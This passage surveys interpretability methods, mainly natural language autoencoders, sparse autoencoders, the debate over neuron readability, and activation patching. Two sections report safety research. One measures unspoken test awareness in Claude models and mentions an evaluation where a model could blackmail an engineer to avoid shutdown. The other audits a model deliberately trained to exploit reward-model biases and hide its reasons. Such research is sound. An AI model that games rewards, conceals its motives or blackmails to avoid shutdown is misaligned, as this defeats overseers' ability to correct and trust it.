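Both models start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It takes the description as input and applies a learned affine map to its own activation at the last token.

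Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers started with supervised training. They cut pieces of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

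After that, the reconstructor can keep learning by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because gradients don't pass through the discrete step of sampling words. For the open models, the researchers sampled several descriptions of each activation and rewarded each according to how closely the reconstructor could recover the activation from it. If three descriptions give reconstruction errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the update makes the first more probable and the third less so. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but people can't understand. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

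The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as user traits that can be inferred from context. Scores rose during training for NLAs on three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. The researchers also checked for a private code between the two models by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only a little, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

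The descriptions still contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved.

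All of these checks test claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. There is no similar text for checking claims about the model's reasoning, so an NLA that produces false quotations may also describe thoughts the model didn't have.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to look for cases where the model represents a situation as a test but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured this across 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's response and had another model grade the NLA description at each. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred directly to a benchmark or a test.

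By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

These percentages depend heavily on the rule of one hit in 50. If each description had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly graded as aware, independently of the others, $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of transcripts would be flagged by accident. Of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, two (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure can also miss awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the NLAs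 found awareness less often than the model stated it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from the relevant passage.

The researchers checked that the measure tracks what the model represents by making two kinds of changes likely to affect the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Adding a vector for "this is a test" to the activations raised NLA-measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within noise.

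The rewriting result fits the researchers' interpretation, but rewriting also changes the text, so a verbaliser that reconstructs the text and judges how artificial it looks would give the same result. The vector experiment is harder to explain that way because it acts on the activations directly. It shows that NLAs can detect the concept when somebody adds it. It is less clear whether an unsteered model on SWE-bench suspects a test or only recognises a familiar format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

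### The auditing test

The same researchers also tested whether NLAs help an investigator study a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. The earlier researchers had trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal its reason for doing so.

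An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target with different sets of tools and won if it identified the root cause. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without them won less than 3%, even with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same generic text. NLAs also raised the win rate when agents had full access to the training data. They didn't help when agents could search only the pretraining data, where a search for "reward model" found the fictitious study almost immediately. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

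The researchers initialised the NLA from the misaligned model, so the verbaliser's weights already held knowledge of the study. When a description mentions "known reward model biases", that knowledge might therefore have come from the verbaliser rather than the activation. However, NLAs trained at a later layer did not produce such mentions, which would be surprising if the verbaliser's weights were the only source. Running the verbaliser with the activation removed or replaced by an irrelevant one would test this more directly.

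### Does the verbaliser just reconstruct the text?

An activation usually contains a good deal of information about the words that produced it. A verbaliser could recover those words and answer from them alone, as any language model would. Researchers call this text inversion. The answer may be right, but they could have learned as much by giving the text to another model.

NLA training could encourage this too. If a description repeated the original text, the reconstructor could run it through its copy of the target's early layers and compute something close to the original activation. Some NLA descriptions contain quotations, as we would expect if this happens in part.

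Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested the objection on questions that earlier work had used to evaluate verbalisers, such as the currency of a country named in the input. In one comparison, they gave an ordinary model the input text and the question without activations. In another, they used 8.8 million passages to train a separate model to rebuild the input from activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over six kinds of question.

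| Method | What the answering model receives | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 |
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | Activations of all input tokens | 0.64 |
| Ordinary model | Original text | 0.64 |
| Ordinary model after inversion | Text rebuilt from activations | 0.64 |

The equal scores show that the trained verbaliser could succeed on this benchmark by reconstructing the input text from the activations, but they don't prove that it does.

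Li and colleagues then tested the verbaliser on facts that only the target model had learned. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and gave the verbaliser activations from text about those people. When the facts fitted stereotypes, so that a person's name suggested their country, the verbaliser named the country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. With invented names and invented facts, accuracy was zero on every attribute.

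They also tested the reverse, using a verbaliser that had learned the invented facts and a target that hadn't. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even a lucky guess presents information from the verbaliser as if it came from the target.

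In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) ran similar checks on the publicly released oracles for two Qwen3 models. They collected neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", from a model's work on complete problems and on problems with a necessary fact missing. In 53 of 54 pairs with the same words but different preceding context, the oracle gave both the same classification. The pairs are informative only if the activations at those words encode whether a fact is missing, which a probe could check.

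In other tests, the oracle repeatedly produced "10" and "12" when asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem, whatever the true answer was. When the researchers edited a model's earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a new reason, the oracle repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens every time it correctly updated its answer. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, so at least some of its answers came from its own weights.

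### Replies and better tests

Karvonen and colleagues responded to the objection by testing their oracles on their own version of Li and colleagues' shuffled biographies. The input contained only a person's name, the facts existed only in the target's weights, and the oracle came from the original model, which had never seen those facts. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full data mixture. This is evidence that the oracles do more than text inversion, though 14% is low. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the target's knowledge was brittle, since it answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The activations may therefore have contained little information about these people.

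Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that NLA descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, while many of the training texts are longer, so a description cannot reproduce those texts in full. A description could still quote the last few sentences. They concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their informativeness tests. They use these tests to compare NLAs with one another, not with other methods.

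*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLA verbalisers, without retraining, to 12 fine-tuned models that each conceal one of three secret words. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions, although it appeared in neither the text nor the verbaliser's training data. However, the models give hints, and a reader could guess "moon" from enough hints about something that lights up the night sky. A fair comparison would give the same hints to a model without access to the activations.

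*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the paper version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and at least one task on which text inversion can't help. The run without activations detects answers that come from the verbaliser's weights, and comparing the verbaliser with a model that sees only the text detects answers that need only the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of this comparison to look for information that a model doesn't state when asked, such as the native language of an essay's writer. It asks the model the same question in 32 phrasings, once with the essay and once with NLA descriptions of activations from the essay.

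A high reconstruction score can't replace these tests, because a description may identify an activation without explaining it. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a method much like NLAs. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this method's descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately and compares the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser to an independent one. If only the jointly trained reconstructor can rebuild the activation, the description may depend on conventions that it and the verbaliser learned together.

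Even a description that passes all of these tests shows only that the activation contains the information. To test whether the model uses it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions and changed the model's activations accordingly. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This made the model switch to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house", but only about half the time.

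Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, although neither word names a number. However, the model's original preference for even numbers varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

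## Splitting activations into features without labels

Unsupervised decomposition looks for parts that recur across millions of activations, whereas a verbaliser describes one activation at a time. Researchers don't have to name a property first, so the method can find properties they didn't think to label. However, they have to work out afterwards what each part represents.

### Principal components

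The oldest method in use is principal component analysis (PCA), which, as Barez and colleagues note, Elman used in his 1991 study. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. If $\mu$ is their mean, it is

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert = 1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(u \cdot (h_i - \mu)\big)^2$$

The second component is the direction of largest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Plotting activations along the first two or three components often shows whether they fall into clusters.

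PCA fails to recover features that a model stores in superposition. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model uses four features, with directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Exactly one is active at a time, and each is active equally often. The variance is then ½ in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any axis, and it can return at most two components for the four features. Yet the data form four separate points. PCA does not use the fact that the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

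### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. The encoder computes a strength $z_i$ for each of $m$ dictionary entries, where $m$ is usually many times the number of coordinates:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

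The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions $d_i$, weighted by these strengths:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both halves to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the feature strengths and so pushes most of them to zero. The directions $d_i$ must have a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

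Take a dictionary with three directions in two dimensions, $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6,-0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.5 for each, and the decoder has no bias. For the activation $h = (2, 0.3)$:

| Feature | $d_i \cdot h$ | After the bias | Strength $z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.44 | −1.94 | 0 |

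The reconstruction is $1.5 \times (1,0) = (1.5, 0)$, with a squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss is $0.34 + 1.5 = 1.84$. A strength of 2 would match the first coordinate exactly, but the loss would rise to $0.09 + 2 = 2.09$. The L1 penalty therefore makes the SAE underestimate the strengths of the features it keeps, a flaw called shrinkage.

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up in 2024, drop the penalty and instead keep the $k$ largest strengths and set the rest to zero. With $k = 1$ and no bias, the example gives a strength of 2 and a reconstruction of $(2, 0)$, with an error of only 0.09. BatchTopK, a variant, limits the average number of features per token across a batch, so a complicated token can use more features than a simple one. Both kinds can still have dead features, which never activate.

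In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. A human rater scored features and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In 2024, the same group reported on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that it had trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The group explicitly based this work on the linear representation and superposition hypotheses, so any weakness in those hypotheses also applies to the resulting features.

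### Naming features and scoring the names

To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages where the feature is strongest, and look for what they have in common. With millions of features, this has to be done by a language model. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the usual scoring method in 2023, originally for neurons. One model writes an explanation from the top passages. Another model sees only the explanation and predicts the activation at each token of other passages, and the score measures how well the predictions track the real values. Another test, which takes less compute, asks a judge to pick out the passages where the feature is active from a mixture.

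Automatically generated feature names can be unreliable. Neuronpedia lists several for one feature in an SAE on the open model Qwen3-32B. One is a string of phrases, "the impact, the most, the risks". Another refers to common function words such as "the" and "is", and a third to words near the beginnings of sentences. These could all be partial descriptions of one pattern, but a researcher who saw only one name would get a different idea of the feature depending on which name it was.

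A single explanation may also miss some of what a neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the passages that activate a neuron most strongly as a mixture of groups, and has language-model agents explain each group separately. Top passages also show only what makes a unit fire, not how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that raises the score of "John" in two contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

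Even a good average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, because SAEs trained on the activations of transformers with random weights can get similar scores on the usual aggregate measures. One possible reason is that text already has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. SAE evaluations therefore need the same untrained baseline that probing researchers adopted in 2019.

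### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

The features an SAE finds depend partly on the size of its dictionary. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three: one responded most to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. All three distinctions are real, so splitting isn't necessarily an error, but it means no dictionary size gives a definitive list of features.

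Absorption is worse, because it leaves gaps in features that seem to have clear meanings. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes it using features for a word's first letter. A feature may fire on most words that start with S but not on "short". This happens because the sparsity term favors using fewer active features. If the dictionary also has a feature for "short", the SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into that feature and activate it alone, which reconstructs the activation as well as activating both would. Someone who used the "starts with S" feature as a detector would then miss "short", and neither the feature's name nor its top examples would reveal the gap.

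The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the initial weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, about 30% were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs were less stable than those with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. A feature that appears in only one of three runs might still correspond to something in the model, since each dictionary could be a different sample from a much larger set of features. If so, a feature's absence from one SAE is hardly evidence that the model lacks the concept.

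### Transcoders and crosscoders

An ordinary SAE describes the model's state at one point by reconstructing the activation it receives. A transcoder approximates a step of computation by predicting an MLP block's output from its input, also using a few active features. Each transcoder feature has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can multiply the output vector of one feature by the input vector of a later one to estimate how strongly the first drives the second along the direct path between them. This lets them trace a circuit through MLP layers, whose neurons would otherwise make this difficult. However, the circuit describes the transcoders rather than the original MLPs, and the transcoders' errors may hide part of what the MLPs do.

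A crosscoder has one set of feature strengths but several decoders. It can read several layers at once, which avoids counting a feature again at every layer it passes through. It can also read two models, say a base model $A$ and the chat model $B$ that developers made from it:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^B$$

(Constants are omitted.) If $d_i^A$ is almost zero and $d_i^B$ is not, then feature $i$ helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations. This suggests but does not prove that chat training created the feature.

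Dumas, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that many such "new" features are false. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty on each decoder vector is 0.5 times its length. For the base model, the length $s$ that minimises $(0.2 - s)^2 + 0.5s$ is 0. For the chat model, the best length is 0.75. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it too. The crosscoder can also rebuild a shared concept with one feature for the chat model and a combination of others for the base model, which makes the first feature look new. To catch both errors, the researchers measured how much each supposedly new feature would help rebuild the base model's activations. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, many features failed this check. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no L1 penalty, had far fewer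 false features, and its chat-only features included several related to refusal and one for personal questions.

### SAE features as probes

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe. A probe trained on a few meaningful features has fewer ways to overfit than one trained on thousands of raw coordinates, so the advantage should be largest when labels are scarce or noisy.

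Kantamneni and colleagues tested this prediction in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Because a method can win on some datasets by luck, they compared two toolkits. One contained only ordinary methods applied to raw activations, such as logistic regression, and the other also contained SAE probes. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose a method from each toolkit. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to the toolkit brought no consistent improvement. SAEs also seemed useful for spotting mislabelled data and accidental correlations, but the researchers found that simpler methods could do the same.

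Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. Linear probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect, even out of distribution. A probe on one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set. A probe on about 20 features did well on held-out data from the training distribution but clearly worse out of distribution. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap with the linear probes. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of features, also did worse out of distribution, so the SAE must have discarded some of the relevant information. The team said it would give SAE research lower priority.

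In hindsight the result isn't so surprising. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks, and a linear probe can already weight every direction in the dictionary. The SAE can only help by making a good solution easier to find, and that benefit has to outweigh its reconstruction error. SAEs also lost to simple baselines on the benchmark AxBench, which added to the disappointment. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, grants that the intuition behind SAEs is clear and precise but complains that training them is more art than science.

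### The case for discovery

Both comparisons start from a property that somebody has already labelled, which is where a probe should do best. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Researchers can read through a list of SAE features to look for properties they didn't know to train a probe for.

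The best evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help discover unknown things comes from HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues, 2025). This method trains an SAE on text embeddings, finds the features that predict an outcome, such as which headline gets more clicks, and uses a language model to turn them into plain-language hypotheses. On real datasets, it produced roughly twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods, with far less computation. However, these findings are about the texts, so they don't show that SAEs will reveal unknown facts about a language model's own computation.

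*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) is closer to that goal. Researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that detect curves at various orientations, with some orientations missing. SAEs revealed additional curve detectors that filled these gaps. This mostly confirmed a prediction, since the researchers had a strong idea of what ought to be there, but the features weren't apparent from any single neuron. However, the agents with an SAE in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing test rarely succeeded without access to the training data. The argument for discovery is sound in principle, but there is still fairly little evidence that SAEs discover important things inside language models.

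### The dispute over neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this was a misreading. He helped establish the view he now rejects, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

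Cammarata proposes that neurons grow by "recursive generalization". One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step led to something related, whereas superposition would combine concepts because they are unrelated and rarely interfere with each other. He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

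For language models, his main estimates come from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in modern models can take large positive or negative values, so he treats each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate unit, called a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The audits involved judging what a pole's activating passages have in common, and the result depends on how many of the weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples were relatively small.

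He contrasts the 90% with two results from 2023, the median score of 0 in Bricken and colleagues' study and the 1.7% from OpenAI's project on automatic explanations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this was not an "apples-to-apples jump". At least three things changed. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. It included only neurons whose automatic explanation scored above 0.7 at predicting activations, which excluded any neuron with one clear function but a poor explanation. Counting poles instead of neurons also turns a neuron with unrelated meanings at its two ends into two clean units.

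It is fairer to compare results on the same model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 points either way, too little to explain the difference from 1.7%. But both the criterion and the tools changed, so we can't tell from these two numbers how much each contributed.

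Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. The worry is that a determined reader can find a common theme in almost any collection of passages. Sometimes the theme is clearly real. Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on encoded web addresses and on Bengali text, and when he decoded the addresses, they also contained "pr". "Do it yourself" is a harder case, because knowing how the neuron came to respond to both meanings doesn't show that they are a single feature.

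Others doubt that readable neurons would explain much. Nanda also points out that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something quite different in combination. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people currently understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

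Testing whether a neuron's description predicts its activity is better than checking whether the description names a plausible theme. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports such tests on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the alternatives were random text, which made the task easier. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues make a more modest claim than the essay. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but argue that a neuron's important activations fall into a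 few roles that a short description can cover.

They also found that the model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations and set the rest to zero. The share needed varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token for the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. As models grow, individual neurons may get easier to interpret while a full explanation of any one prediction gets longer.

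Work from outside Goodfire supports parts of the claim. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, which removes one reason for training a dictionary before tracing circuits. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The same neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

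None of this eliminates superposition in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemanticity are distinct. GPT-2 small has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons, all of which write to a stream with 768 dimensions. Even if each neuron responded to a single feature, their output vectors could not all be perpendicular, so features read from the stream would still interfere with one another.

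Neurons do have the practical advantage of needing no training or labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions, their outputs and the passages that activated them most, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally outperformed keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had done worse than probes.

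## Removing and swapping activations to test whether information is used

Reading an activation doesn't show whether the model uses the information in it. To test this, researchers change the activation and compare the output with that of an unchanged run on the same prompt. The result depends on what replaces the original activation and on how the rest of the model responds.

### Activation patching

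Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations carry several kinds of information at once, such as the language of the prompt and the landmark it names. A researcher who wants to study the landmark picks a second prompt that differs only in that respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and then does the following:

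1. Run the model on the clean prompt about the Colosseum and save its activations.
2. Run it on the changed prompt about the Louvre and record the output. This is the control run.
3. Run the changed prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as an MLP's output at the landmark's last token, with the saved one.
4. Compare the outputs of steps 2 and 3, then repeat for other activations.

The usual measure is the logit difference, $LD$, which here is the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

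$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{changed}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the changed run and 2 in the patched run, the recovery is $(2 - (-1))/(3 - (-1)) = 0.75$, so patching one activation restores three quarters of the difference between the clean and changed runs.

Probabilities are a less reliable measure because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit differences can also mislead, since a patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit for "Paris" and look like a partial recovery of "Rome". It therefore helps to check both logits separately.

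Patching can also go in the other direction, from the changed run into the clean one. Copying a clean activation into the changed run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the original activation was necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model's answer depends on components A and B:

| How the answer depends on A and B | Restore A in the changed run | Replace A in the clean run |
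|---|---|---|
| Needs both | No effect | Answer breaks |
| Needs either one | Answer returns | No effect |

A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore conclude that A is irrelevant. Patching between two prompts also reveals only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre won't reveal the parts of the model that determine that the answer should be a place, since the model uses them for both prompts.

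### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation removes the information in an activation instead of replacing it with a chosen alternative. The simplest version sets the activation to zero, but zero isn't neutral. If a neuron's activation is 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half, later layers have adapted to a value of about 5. Setting it to zero is a much bigger change than switching between 4 and 6.

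Mean ablation sets the neuron to its average, 5, which removes the variation and keeps the constant part. The inputs used for the average determine what information is removed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied sentences in which one name appears twice. They averaged activations over similar sentences with three different names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

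The value 5 is still one this neuron never takes. Resampled ablation avoids this problem by using the activation from another input, which is either 4 or 6. Because the replacement carries information specific to that input, researchers average the effect over many draws. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resampled ablation to zero and mean ablation, partly because it tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

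### Gradient approximations and their errors

Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation tested. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, each with an activation at every token. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. In the form that *Conversations* (2025) uses, the estimate for an activation $a$ is

$$\Delta LD \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{changed}}) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{changed}}$$

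Attribution patching assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the activation's value in the changed run and its value in the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is $LD = \max(0, a - 1)$, where the activation $a$ is 0 in the changed run and 3 in the clean run. An exact patch raises the logit difference from 0 to 2. But the gradient at $a = 0$ is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

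Something similar happens in attention. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slight change to its query hardly alters the weights, although a full patch might redirect them completely. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that this causes the estimate to miss components, and addressed it by recomputing the attention weights exactly. They also found that a component's positive and negative effects through different paths can nearly cancel, so small errors dominate the estimate.

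Patching in stages can show whether the straight-line assumption holds. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) blends clean and corrupted activations in varying proportions and plots the change in the target token's logit. If the curve is far from straight, a gradient taken at one end will be misleading. The safest approach is to shortlist activations with attribution patching and then patch those exactly, though this can't recover a component that the approximation missed.

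### Where models recall facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where factual recall happens in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restored activations from the noise-free run, one location at a time.

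Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries them to the end of the prompt.

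"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested where a model stores facts by changing the weights of one MLP layer so that a subject would retrieve a different fact, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. The method, called ROME, worked well, which seemed to confirm that the layer stored the original fact.

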